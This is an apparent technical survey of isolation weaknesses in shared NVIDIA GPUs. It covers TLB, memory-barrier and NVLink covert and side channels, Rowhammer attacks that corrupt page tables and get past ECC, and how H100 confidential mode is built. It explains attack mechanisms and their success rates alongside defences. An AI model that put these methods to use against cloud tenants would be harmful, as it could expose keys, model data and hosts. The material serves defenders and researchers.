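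| Profile | Number of instances | Compute slices each | Share of compute each | Memory each | Share of memory each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3g.40gb | 1 | 3 of 7 | 43% | about 40 GB | 50% |
| 1g.10gb | 4 | 1 of 7 | 14% | about 10 GB | 12.5% |

This division uses all 7 compute slices (3 + 4) and all 80 GB of memory (40 + 4 × 10). A language model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 14 GB for its weights, so it would fit in the large instance but not in a small one.

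Other splits waste part of the chip. Two 3g.40gb instances take all the memory and leave one compute slice that nobody can use. Seven 1g.10gb instances leave one memory slice and some compute units unused. For an 80 GB H100, the output of NVIDIA's management tool reproduced in *nvidia-smi* lists 16 compute units and 9.75 GiB of memory for each of these instances, so seven of them use 112 of the chip's 132 compute units.

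### Covert channels between partitions

NVIDIA describes MIG instances on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips as "fully isolated". AWS tells customers in *Use multi-instance GPUs (MIG) with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* that a workload on one instance "cannot affect a workload on another". Researchers have since found several ways that a workload on one instance can affect a workload on another. The experiments below measured small delays that one tenant's activity causes for another, but none of them let a tenant read a neighbour's memory.

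An attacker can use these delays in a covert channel or a side channel. In a covert channel, a sender program deliberately causes delays, and a receiver program measures them to decode a message. The attacker must first get the sender into the victim's partition, for example by hiding it in a machine-learning framework that the victim installs. Covert channels matter most when the victim's program has no network access and could not otherwise send data out. In a side channel, the victim runs only its normal programs, and the attacker learns what it can from the delays they cause.

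Zhang, Allen and colleagues found the first covert channel across MIG. Looking up an address in the page tables is slow, so the GPU keeps recent translations in small caches called translation lookaside buffers (TLBs). There are three levels of TLB. The last serves the whole chip, and MIG does not divide it on the A30 and A100. A memory access takes less than 850 clock cycles if any TLB holds the translation and more than 1,250 if none does, so the difference is easy to measure.

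The last-level TLB on these chips has two halves. To send a 0, the sender reads 11 pages whose translations displace the receiver's entries in one half. To send a 1, it does the same in the other half. The receiver repeatedly reads its own pages, times each access, and infers the bit from which half has become slow. On an A30 with two instances, the channel carried 31.47 kilobits per second with 0.21% errors, or 18.04 kilobits per second with no errors when the pauses between bits were longer.

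The researchers also tested the channel on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rents out MIG instances, by registering several accounts and getting three of them onto the same A100. The channel still carried 25.42 kilobits per second while the "victim" was training an image-recognition network. Ordinary programs interfere little because the TLBs inside each partition can cover up to 64 GB, more memory than any instance on that GPU has, so the programs rarely need the last-level TLB.

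At 31 kilobits per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes less than a hundredth of a second to send, but a gigabyte of model weights takes about three days. The channel is therefore a serious threat to keys and short texts and a much smaller one to large models.

On the newer H100, Gu, Levine and colleagues found a different channel that uses memory barriers, which are instructions that make earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. The driver appears to issue barriers whenever a program launches a kernel, and their effects reach the L2 cache banks of every instance. The receiver issues thousands of load instructions of a particular kind at once, and these take about 0.7% longer when a neighbour is launching kernels. The researchers got the same results on the H200.

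Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that all MIG instances on the GH200 also share just 256 hardware counters, which record how often the GPU reads pages directly from the CPU's main memory. After 256 reads, the driver moves the page to GPU memory. A sender can signal to a receiver by taking over the counters the receiver needs, so that the receiver's count is lost and its page does not move when it should. The researchers built a second channel from delays in the driver, which all tenants on this machine share because NVIDIA doesn't support vGPU on Arm processors.

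| Covert channel between MIG instances | GPU | Kilobits per second | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-level TLB (Zhang, Allen and colleagues) | A30 | 31.47 | 0.21% errors |
| Last-level TLB, victim training a network | A100, commercial cloud | 25.42 | 0.47% errors |
| Memory barriers (Gu, Levine and colleagues) | H100 | 1.57 | rate already allows for errors |
| Page-move counters (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | GH200 | 8.5 | 1.5% errors |
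| Driver delays (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | GH200 | 8.1 | 4% errors; worked in about half of runs |

All of these work with ordinary user rights. Other programs on the GPU can slow them down. With two other programs busy, the barrier channel's speed fell to as little as 0.77 kilobits per second.

MIG instances also share the PCIe link to the CPU, and Miao and colleagues used contention on it to build another channel. Under MPS, they used the memory's clock speed as a signal. On an RTX 3080, the memory runs at 405 MHz when idle and jumps to 9,251 MHz when any program launches a kernel, even an empty one. Every user can read the clock speed through NVIDIA's monitoring library, so a sender can encode a number in how long the speed stays high. The channel is slow, since the tests spaced kernels half a second to four seconds apart, but dividing up the memory would not stop it.

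### What a victim gives away

A side channel is more worrying for most customers because the attacker does not need to plant anything. It is also harder to build. The attacker usually records the timing patterns of many known programs, trains a classifier on them, and then uses it to match the victim's pattern to one of those programs.

Language models produce recognisable patterns because they launch kernels in a regular rhythm. The GPU runs long kernels with wide gaps between launches during prefill, then many short ones during decoding. Gu, Levine and colleagues could detect both phases from a neighbouring instance on the H100. Each output token adds a decoding step, so the duration of decoding gives the length of the answer. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small public model, they determined answer lengths between 30 and 100 tokens exactly in 97.4% of cases. Prompt length is harder to measure on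 some models. With Llama-3.2 1B, prefill was too short for a useful estimate.

The lengths of a prompt and its answer can hint at the kind of task. Summarising usually involves a long prompt and a short answer, while writing a text from scratch usually involves a short prompt and a long answer. But the attack works well only if the model handles one request at a time. With a larger batch, the attacker might see several lengths without knowing which belongs to which prompt, so a busy public chatbot would reveal much less. The researchers argue that small MIG instances, however, are likely to serve single users.

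On the A100 and A30, launching a kernel does not trigger barriers that a neighbour can detect. The covert channel still works there, but the side channel does not.

Virtual GPUs have a different weakness. The virtual machines take turns on the GPU, so an attacker cannot detect delays while they happen. Jin and colleagues filled the last-level TLB during their own time slice, waited for the victim's slice, and checked which of their entries had disappeared. On an A10, they could tell from the pattern which of 100 websites someone was visiting on a virtual desktop. They could also tell whether an opponent in Counter-Strike 2 was hiding behind a particular wall.

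| GPU and sharing | What the attacker learned | Accuracy | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A30, MIG (Zhang, Allen and colleagues) | which of 6 machine-learning frameworks | 100% | the framework is starting up |
| H100, MIG (Gu, Levine and colleagues) | which of 20 language models | 94% (F1 score) | requests handled one at a time |
| GH200, MIG (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | which of 20 language models | 94% | both tenants use the same driver |
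| GH200, MIG (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | which of 25 CPU test programs | 89% | the victim need not use the GPU |
| A10, vGPU (Jin and colleagues) | which of 100 websites | 91% | a virtual machine on the victim's GPU |

These accuracy figures are probably higher than an attacker would achieve in practice. In each case, the classifier chose from a fixed list that included the right answer, but a real victim may be running something that is not on the list. Conditions also vary between machines. When Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained a classifier on one cloud provider's GH200 and tested it on another's, it identified the model 72% of the time, still far above the 5% expected from guessing.

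Traffic on the PCIe link reveals less about a language model that fits in GPU memory, because the weights cross the link only once. Gu, Levine and colleagues note that earlier PCIe attacks targeted models in training or models too large for the GPU, both of which constantly transfer data over the link.

Video engines can also leak information. Miao and colleagues found that, under MPS, the time a video encoder spends at full load is proportional to the video's frame rate, length, width and height. Any user on the GPU can read the encoder's load, so another tenant can estimate how large the video is.

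### Links between whole GPUs

A customer who rents a whole GPU avoids all the channels inside the chip. But large servers connect their GPUs with NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed link, and traffic on these links can be visible to other tenants.

In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2023) built a covert channel between two GPUs that carried about 4 MB per second, roughly a thousand times the rate of the TLB channel. Sending a gigabyte of model weights at that speed takes about four minutes. The attack used the remote GPU's cache. It requires the attacker's GPU to have access to memory on the victim's, according to Gu, Levine and colleagues, but a cloud provider can refuse that access.

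Contention on the link itself is harder to avoid. *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) showed that programs on two V100s could pass a message without special privileges by timing transfers, which took about 28,000 clock cycles when the link was free and 68,000 when the sender kept it busy. In *NVBleed* (2025), Zhang, Marquez and colleagues used the same effect to send 70.59 kilobits per second with a 4.78% error rate.

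They then tested Google Cloud, where two virtual machines each had their own V100 GPUs. The machines did not communicate, but NVLink physically connected their GPUs. The contention attack did not work across the virtual machines, but an attack using NVIDIA's performance counters did, because some of these count all the traffic on a link, including other users' traffic. The victim was rendering 3D characters with Blender, a graphics program that sends data between GPUs for each frame. From a different virtual machine, the attacker could identify which of 50 characters the victim was rendering, with an F1 score of more than 88%.

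NVIDIA had already released a driver update that lets administrators block ordinary users from reading these counters. It did not help here because customers control the driver inside their own virtual machine. The attacker installed an older version, and the attack worked regardless of which driver the victim used. A cloud company has to block the counters somewhere the customer cannot reach, or disconnect the links between different customers' GPUs.

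These tests used P100 and V100 GPUs, and the researchers left newer NVLink designs for later work. In its reply to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, NVIDIA stated that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. The Google Cloud result shows that at least one large provider once let them share it. A customer who rents only some of the GPUs in a server should ask whether the NVLink connections to the other GPUs are turned off.

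### Replies from vendors

NVIDIA has mostly left these leaks to be addressed in later chips. Zhang, Allen and colleagues reported the TLB channel in October 2022 and had heard nothing further when they published a year later. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which has an NVIDIA co-author, confirms that MIG leaves this cache undivided and adds that the sharing slows down neighbouring programs. Gu, Levine and colleagues report that NVIDIA has since said Hopper chips such as the H100 mitigate the TLB channel, but this does not help customers on A100s.

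In March 2025, NVIDIA decided that the behaviour used in the attack on virtual GPUs was not a bug, though it promised better TLB isolation in newer designs. It acknowledged the barrier channel and asked the researchers to wait three months before publishing, until October 2025. That channel worked on every driver version the researchers tried, from August 2024 to July 2025, so updating the driver does not remove it.

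AMD's MI300X has a partition mode called Core Partitioned X-celerator (CPX), which Gu, Levine and colleagues describe as similar to MIG. They told AMD about their findings but had no AMD hardware to test. It is unknown whether barriers in one CPX partition affect another.

### Countermeasures

The most complete fix is to divide the shared part in hardware, as MIG already does with the L2 cache, but this requires new chips. Researchers have proposed several partial measures for existing chips.

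Zhang, Allen and colleagues built a guard program that runs in its own small MIG instance and monitors the last-level TLB. If it detects unusual activity, it floods the TLB with its own entries so the receiver can no longer read the signal. Another tenant's training job took about 79 minutes with or without the guard. The operator cannot rent out the guard's instance, which takes up about a seventh of the GPU on models that allow seven instances and about a quarter on those that allow four.

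For virtual GPUs, NVIDIA could empty the TLBs after every time slice, but each program would then have to rebuild its address translations many times a second. Jin and colleagues doubt that cloud providers would accept the slowdown. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* describes another proposal, TLB-pilot, which assigns programs to different groups of compute units so that they use different TLBs. Zhang, Allen and colleagues object that its designers did not know about the last-level TLB, which all compute units share.

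Tenants can partly hide their own patterns. A tenant with two MIG instances could run a program in the second that issues barriers at random. Adding the extra barriers to the main program would also work, but would slow it down considerably. A developer could also combine many short kernels into a few long ones, leaving fewer launches to observe. This is difficult for programs built on NVIDIA's closed libraries, which use short kernels that customers cannot change.

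How much isolation a tenant needs depends on the data. A prompt's text is reasonably safe from side channels in a MIG instance, because the published attacks recover lengths and model names but not words. Time-slicing and MPS offer less protection, and researchers have already used bit flips to corrupt the page tables that programs depend on in those modes. A covert channel of even a few kilobits per second is enough to do damage if the tenant has encryption keys to protect or runs software it does not fully trust. A whole GPU with no links to other customers' GPUs removes most of the known channels, but it uses up to seven times the hardware of the smallest partition.

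## Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory

Rowhammer lets a tenant change data it has no permission to access, whereas timing attacks only reveal what a neighbour is doing. Researchers published five Rowhammer attacks on NVIDIA cards in 2025 and 2026. The first could only corrupt a victim's data, but the later ones used a few flipped bits to take control of all GPU memory and sometimes the whole machine.

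### How hammering flips a bit

GPU main memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell. The cells lie in rows, and the chip has to activate a whole row to read any part of it. Each activation makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak a little faster. The GPU normally refreshes every row within 32 milliseconds, before enough charge leaks to change a bit. But a program that activates one row thousands of times between two refreshes can drain a weak cell nearby until its bit changes. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested four workstation cards and found that the minimum number of activations needed to change a bit was between 12,300 and 15,800 on each card.

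The attacker's program never reads or writes the victim's row, so page tables cannot stop it.

Memory chips have a built-in defence that tracks rows a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers get around it by also activating many decoy rows. The tracker has room for only about 16 rows, so it loses track of the row used in the attack.

### GPUHammer and damaged model weights

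*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), from the University of Toronto, demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card. The attack flipped eight bits across four banks (groups of memory rows) in an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. The researchers used flips like these to damage neural network weights. One flip cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*.

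A single bit can do this because computers store each fraction with a few exponent bits, which set its scale. In the standard 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into 32,768. One weight that large can overwhelm the effect of every other weight in its layer.

GPUHammer gave an attacker little control. The manufacturing process determines where the weak cells are, so the attack works only if the victim's weights are stored in one. The attacker also learns nothing about the weights, and the owner can detect the damage by comparing them with a clean copy.

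### Why one wrong address opens the whole GPU

Page tables are a better target. Flipping one bit of the physical address in a page table entry changes that address by a power of two. Suppose an entry points to a page 6 GB into GPU memory. In binary, 6 is 4 + 2, so if the bit worth 4 GB flips from 1 to 0, the entry points to the page at 2 GB, and the program's reads and writes go there instead. The GPU does not check whether the driver wrote that address.

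A bit flip in the attacker's own page table usually makes an entry point to a page that is empty or holds someone's data, which gives the attacker access to that page only. But if the entry now points to another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker's program can edit that table like ordinary data. By writing physical addresses into it, the program can read or change any page in GPU memory without more hammering.

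Most of the attacker's work is finding a weak cell, getting the driver to place a page table on it, and getting another page table placed where the changed address will point. Lin and colleagues found in GPUBreach that NVIDIA's driver puts its first page tables far from users' data, but once that region is full, it takes more space from the same pool that users draw on. Page tables can then end up beside rows that the attacker controls.

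Three teams presented attacks of this kind in 2026. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues hammered the rows on both sides of the target and attacked several banks at once. They report an average of 129 flips per bank, compared with two for GPUHammer, though *GPUThor* gives their average as 94.8. They also tested 25 cards and found flips on nearly all the A6000s, so GPUHammer's result did not come from one unusually weak card.

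*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, targeted the page directory, the level above the last page table. A single bit flip in an address there is enough to replace a whole page table with one the attacker has forged. They also extended the attack to the GeForce RTX 3060, a common desktop card, where they found 1,171 flips, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. GPUBreach, the third attack, went furthest in showing what an intruder can do with this access.

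### Stolen keys and a sabotaged library

Lin and colleagues used GPUBreach to steal private keys from cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU. The private key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds during each key exchange, so the attacker had to copy the right page at the right moment. The attack recovered the full key in 44 of 1,000 exchanges, which is enough against a server that performs many exchanges. Model weights are easier to steal because they stay in memory for as long as the server runs.

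Sabotaging cuBLAS, NVIDIA's mathematics library, took more preparation. The library contained 5,436 branch instructions, which determine what a program does next. Disabling branches at random achieved nothing useful in 1,000 attempts over 24 hours. A systematic search then found a suitable branch in less than two hours. Disabling that branch reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models to about 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. Running times changed by less than 7%.

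This sabotage is harder to notice than GPUHammer's because the weights remain intact. A customer who checks them will find nothing wrong, and ordinary users cannot inspect the library's code once it is in GPU memory.

### From the GPU to the rest of the machine

An entry in a GPU's page table can also refer to the server's main memory, and a two-bit field in the entry marks which memory the address belongs to. An attacker who can edit entries can therefore make the GPU access main memory. With the IOMMU off, nothing blocks this access. GDDRHammer and GeForge both used it to take over the host, but neither can do so when the IOMMU is on. Lin and colleagues note that Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, commonly leaves the IOMMU off by default, so many machines are exposed.

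GPUBreach succeeded with the IOMMU enabled. The IOMMU has to let the GPU access some buffers in main memory, because the GPU and its driver exchange messages there. NVIDIA's driver trusted these messages. In one case, it copied as many pieces as the message specified into a buffer with room for 16, without checking that they would fit. A forged message could therefore make the driver overwrite operating-system kernel data next to the buffer. Lin and colleagues used this to give an ordinary program root privileges, or full control of the operating system.

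In dozens of places, the driver used values from the GPU without checking them. The exploit worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. The attacker must already know where certain data lies in the operating-system kernel, which known side channels can reveal.

| Attack | Cards with flips | ECC setting | What the attacker gains | IOMMU setting needed to take over the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
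| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | off | damage to a victim's data | host not attacked |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | off | all GPU memory, then the host | off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | off | all GPU memory, then the host | off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | off | all GPU memory, then the host | on or off |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | off; also on for the A6000 | all GPU memory, then the host | with ECC on: either setting for a triple flip, off for a double flip |

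Root access matters most where customers share an operating system, such as when their containers run on the same server. A customer who rents a virtual machine with a passthrough GPU usually already has root access inside it, and the driver runs there too, so attacking the driver would gain the customer little. To reach the provider's host, the customer would have to get past the IOMMU some other way, which none of these teams demonstrated.

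### What ECC does with one, two and three flips

The first four attacks worked only with ECC off. Until 2026, turning it on was a good defense against them, because bit flips were so rare that two almost never occurred close together.

NVIDIA does not publish its ECC design, but Lin and colleagues inferred from their experiments that these cards store one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. Codes of this kind allow only certain combinations of data and check bits, and any two valid combinations differ in at least four bits. The effect of a flip follows from that distance:

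- **One flip** leaves the stored bits one step from the correct combination and at least three from any other. The hardware restores the correct one, and the program continues.
- **Two flips** leave the bits two steps from the correct combination, and possibly two steps from others as well. The hardware can tell that something is wrong but not which bits to repair, so it reports an uncorrectable error.
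- **Three flips** can leave the bits only one step from a wrong combination. The hardware then "repairs" a fourth bit, records a successful correction and passes on data with four errors.

An attacker therefore needs two or three flips within the same 16 bytes. GPUThor was the first GPU attack to produce enough flips for this.

### How GPUThor produces more flips

The earlier attacks spent most of their time on decoys. GPUHammer activated the row that mattered about once per refresh command, and the GPU issues these commands roughly every 1.9 microseconds. Over a full refresh cycle, this gives:

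32 milliseconds ÷ 1.9 microseconds ≈ 16,800 activations

That is barely more than the 12,300 to 15,800 that the most vulnerable cells need, so only the very weakest flipped.

Repeating the important accesses more often does not help, because a GPU tends to merge repeated requests for the same row into one activation. Lin and colleagues found a way to keep the requests separate. They also found that the memory's own defence acts much less often than earlier teams had assumed, which left more time between decoys. Using both findings, they raised the count to about 110,000 activations per cycle.

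The tests hammered four banks on each of four cards for 24 hours per bank, with ECC off. The last two columns of the table give the time to find a usable bit flip and take over the page tables.

| Card | Flips per GB | Double flips within 16 bytes | Triple flips within 16 bytes | Takeover time with GPUHammer's method | Takeover time with GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 114,000 | 53 | 0 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |
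| RTX A5000 | 377,000 | 306 | 2 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | 75,000 | 15 | 0 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4000 | 72,000 | 13 | 0 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |

The four cards together had 387 double flips and two triple flips. The best known attack on the DDR4 memory used with CPUs produces up to 550,000 flips per GB, and the A5000's count is only somewhat lower. The shorter takeover times matter as much as the totals, because a tenant who needs 22 hours on the same card may lose it or attract attention before finishing, while a one-minute attack fits into almost any rental.

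### Taking over a card with ECC on

The team owned only the A6000 and rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that left ECC off and did not let customers switch it on. All their experiments with ECC on therefore used the A6000. About a day of hammering on each of four banks produced 94 double flips and one triple flip.

A double flip is enough to disrupt other tenants, because an uncorrectable error on these cards ends every program on the GPU, which then needs a reset. The A6000 had about one such error per hour of hammering. If each recovery takes 0.3 hours, as another study found for cloud machines, the card would be out of service for around 5.5 hours a day. The researchers estimate that an A5000 would fail every 20 minutes.

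After each of these errors, the GPU also retires the affected row and replaces it with one of eight spare rows in the same bank. The ninth error in a bank marks the card as defective, which happened to the A6000 within 18 hours. A tenant could trigger this on a provider's card, and a dishonest owner could trigger it to claim a free replacement.

A double flip can also lead to a takeover, because running kernels continue for about 10 milliseconds after the hardware detects the error and can use the corrupted data. If that data is a page-table entry, the GPU follows the wrong address. The attacker can't allocate memory during this interval, so it has to put the second page table in position beforehand. The remaining steps take less than one millisecond. With the IOMMU off, the attacker's program can therefore gain root privileges before the GPU crashes and keep them afterward. Of the 94 double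 flips, 26 were in positions that suited the attack.

The triple flip removed the time limit because ECC recorded a successful correction and the GPU kept running. The researchers could then use GPUBreach's route through the driver to gain root privileges with both ECC and the IOMMU on. Finding suitable flips without setting off alarms took four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

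ECC therefore still slows the attack from one minute to days. The demonstration assumed that the attacker had the GPU to itself, because the attack depends on predicting where the driver will place data. It showed that an unprivileged user can take over a machine with ECC on, but nobody has yet shown the same attack stealing data from another active user on a card with ECC.

### Which GPUs are at risk

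All the published bit flips come from cards in NVIDIA's Ampere generation (2020) with GDDR6 memory. Lin and colleagues found no flips when they tried GPUThor on other cards, including the A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090 and A30, a data-centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to CyberInsider (2026), NVIDIA also reported none on the devices it tested with HBM2e or GDDR6X, a faster version of GDDR6.

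This is encouraging for AI customers because NVIDIA's main AI chips, such as the A100, H100 and B200, use HBM. But the tests covered only 1 GB of memory per card and used attack patterns designed for different chips. The cards that showed no bit flips may have better defences that a new pattern could defeat, or they may not be vulnerable at all. Newer memory types such as HBM3 and GDDR7 add error correction inside the memory chip, but researchers have already overcome similar protection in DDR5 memory for CPUs.

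Data-centre chips from the A100 onwards can also respond to an uncorrectable error by ending only the program that hit it, which makes it harder for one tenant to crash the others. Their ECC still has the same basic limit, so a triple flip would get past it if an attacker managed to produce one.

Whether an attack works also depends on how customers share a card. The teams mostly assumed that tenants take turns on a GPU or share it through containers, as some clouds allow. GPUBreach does not work when virtual GPUs take turns on one card, because NVIDIA then disables a memory feature that the attack requires. Lin and colleagues list the result as unknown for MIG and GPU confidential mode.

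### NVIDIA's advice and the cloud companies' response

In July 2025, after GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on system-level ECC on workstation and data-centre cards from Volta to Blackwell. NVIDIA said the risk depends on "DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings", according to The Hacker News (2025). Hopper and Blackwell cards that have ECC inside the memory chip enable this built-in ECC automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

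NVIDIA revised this advice because of GPUThor. It issued a new notice on 21 August 2026, and the researchers planned to release their exploit code on 15 November, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a network that pools computers for research, summarised the notice for its members. NVIDIA now recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU, and data-centre products for customers who need more assurance. It also tells administrators to watch for memory errors, unexpected resets and replaced rows, and to review how they share GPUs. A driver update cannot fully fix the problem because the weakness is in the memory chips.

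Monitoring would expose a careless attacker, since hammering with ECC on causes many corrected errors. But the counter for these errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. The GPU also does not replace a row after a triple flip, the most dangerous case, so an administrator who watches only for replaced rows would miss it.

Cloud companies have disclosed little about their response to these attacks. The Toronto researchers reported GPUBreach and GPUThor to Google, Microsoft and AWS. Google paid them a $600 reward for GPUBreach, and their papers mention no action by Microsoft or AWS. The researchers also informed the provider whose cards had ECC turned off. A customer who rents a GDDR6 card should ask whether ECC and the IOMMU are on, because the provider may control both settings.

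More lasting protection would have to come from NVIDIA and the memory makers. NVIDIA could change the driver to keep all page tables away from users' data and to check every value it receives from the GPU. Future GPUs could attach a cryptographic code to each page-table entry, so that the hardware would reject an altered address however many bits had changed. Memory chips could also count the activations of every row, so that decoy rows could not overwhelm the tracking. These designs exist mainly for CPUs, and Lin and colleagues note that nobody has yet measured how much they would slow a GPU or how much of its memory they would use.

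## How a confidential GPU shuts out the operator

Page tables, MIG and ECC protect tenants from one another, but the operator can turn off MIG and ECC and read GPU memory from the host. GPU confidential mode, which NVIDIA introduced with the H100 in 2023, is meant to prevent the host from reading that memory. It works only with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU.

The CPU keeps devices out of the confidential virtual machine's private memory, so data for a device has to pass through shared memory that the operator can read. This works for a disk or a network card, which can store or pass on data that the virtual machine has already encrypted. A GPU has to compute on the data, so it needs its own keys and a place to hold decrypted data where the operator can't access it.

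NVIDIA has published few details of how its confidential GPUs shut out the operator. Much of what outsiders know comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, in which Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University examined an H100. They added logging to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, intercepted calls from the closed parts, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

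### What the operator can try

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists the attacks the design should resist: software attacks, basic physical attacks, attacks on the cryptography, and attempts to bring back old data or software. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service.

| What the operator might do | Covered? | Main defence |
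|---|---|---|
| Read the virtual machine's memory through the hypervisor | yes | the CPU's memory encryption |
| Record or change traffic on the PCIe link | yes | encryption with an authentication tag |
| Send an old message again | yes | message counters |
| Install altered or outdated GPU firmware | yes | NVIDIA's signatures, and attestation |
| Read GPU memory or registers from the host | yes | a firewall on the GPU |
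| Use remote-maintenance or debugging ports | yes | the GPU restricts or disables them |
| Cut the power or withhold the GPU | no | none |
| Open the chip package and probe inside | no | only the difficulty of doing it |

NVIDIA uses "basic" physical attacks to mean attacks with interposers, small boards that someone places on the PCIe link or between the CPU and its memory to watch the traffic. Gu and colleagues exclude attacks that open the chip package because the layers inside are so dense that an attacker would probably destroy the chip.

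The customer still has to trust NVIDIA, which signs all the firmware on the GPU, and the maker of the CPU. Researchers have broken the CPU's protections several times, as a later section describes. The software inside the virtual machine matters just as much, because the GPU driver runs there and holds the keys. An intruder who gets into the virtual machine can also get at the data on the GPU.

### Starting an H100 in confidential mode

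Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023), in *Hopper Confidential Computing*, describe the start-up sequence:

1. The operator writes the mode setting to a small permanent memory chip attached to the GPU.
2. The operator resets the GPU, and its firmware scrubs the memory and registers.
3. The firmware sets up the firewall and then opens the PCIe link.
4. The driver in the confidential virtual machine agrees on encryption keys with the GPU.
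5. The virtual machine requests an attestation report and checks it.
6. If the check succeeds, the GPU may run CUDA programs.

The operator has to turn on the GPU's confidential computing mode, which is meant to keep the operator out. A dishonest operator could leave it off, but the attestation report records the mode, so a customer who checks the report will notice.

The scrub in step 2 fixes a problem seen in the 2014 experiments, in which a GPU reset left old data in memory. On Hopper GPUs, every reset starts a scrub of all memory, whether or not confidential mode is on. Nertney (2023) adds in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that the GPU locks its memory until the scrub has finished, so an operator cannot restart the GPU and quickly read what was there. This should also protect customers who don't use confidential mode, if the cloud company resets the GPU between customers.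 The claim is NVIDIA's own, and Gu and colleagues did not test it.

**Secure boot** ensures that the GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA. Permanent code on the chip checks the firmware of a small processor called the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). On some boards, a separate security chip also checks this firmware. The FSP then checks the first part of the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU. That part checks and starts the rest.

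The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, which places it in unprotected main memory for the GPU to fetch. The operator can alter it there, but an altered copy fails the signature check.

A third processor, SEC2, handles security tasks such as scrubbing. Gu and colleagues concluded, mainly from patents, that SEC2 also creates the protected region and produces the attestation report, while Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud attributed both tasks to the FSP. Which processor performs them has little effect on security, because both are inside the trusted area and run signed firmware.

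**The key exchange** lets the driver and the GPU agree on a secret over a link that the operator can watch. NVIDIA uses a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In its simplest form, both sides know a large prime number p and a base g. The driver picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p, the remainder after dividing g^a by p. The GPU picks a secret b and sends g^b mod p. Each side then raises the number it received to its own secret power:

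(g^b)^a = (g^a)^b = g^(ab) (mod p)

The driver and the GPU now have the same number, and someone who saw only the two messages has no practical way to calculate it. But the exchange alone does not prove who is at the other end. An operator could impersonate each to the other, and the customer needs attestation to rule this out.

From the shared secret, the driver and GPU derive 44 separate keys.

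| Part of the GPU | Keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | management commands, small memory transfers and fault reports |
| SEC2 | 6 | commands that set up secure work, and scrubbing |
| Copy engines | 32 | bulk data: 8 engines × 2 directions × 2 kinds of software |

The two kinds of software are ordinary programs and the driver's privileged parts. Separate keys limit the damage if one leaks and stop the operator from passing off a message from one channel as one from another.

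The driver can load only once after each reset, so when the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU stays locked until the operator resets it. The reset scrubs the memory and destroys the keys.

### The firewall and the protected region

A host normally controls a PCIe device through windows in the host's address space called base address registers (BARs). On the H100, BAR0 covers 16 MB of control registers, and BAR2 gives access to GPU memory. When confidential mode is off, an operator can use these windows to change the GPU's settings or read a customer's data.

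In confidential mode, the firewall hides most of the registers and blocks host access to the protected region, which takes up most of GPU memory. It also blocks other GPUs from reaching that region over NVLink. A small part of the memory stays open for encrypted commands and for encrypted data from other GPUs.

The GPU also has to stop data from leaking out. If a kernel could write to unprotected memory, a bug or malicious code could put a customer's prompts where the operator can read them. Once a compute unit has used the protected region, the GPU blocks its access to all other memory, and any attempt to reach it causes a fault. Copy engines can write outside the region, but the hardware encrypts whatever they take from it.

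NVIDIA's confidential mode also disables a debugging port and the performance counters, the feature that let an attacker identify 3D characters across virtual machines on Google Cloud. Servers usually contain a small separate computer for remote maintenance, called a baseboard management controller, and confidential mode lets it read only basic information about the GPU's health.

Developers need performance counters to speed up their programs, so NVIDIA offers a third setting, "devtools", which turns them back on. NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about how much else this changes. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud say the protections are off, while Nertney and Mandakolathur say all the encryption still works. Either way, devtools is the wrong setting for real secrets, and a GPU in this mode fails attestation, according to release notes from NVIDIA (2025).

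### 1,042 registers that still answer

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all of BAR0 from the host, four bytes at a time, first with confidential mode off and then with it on. Each scan took 4,194,304 reads.

| Result of a read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A nonzero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | about 12% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

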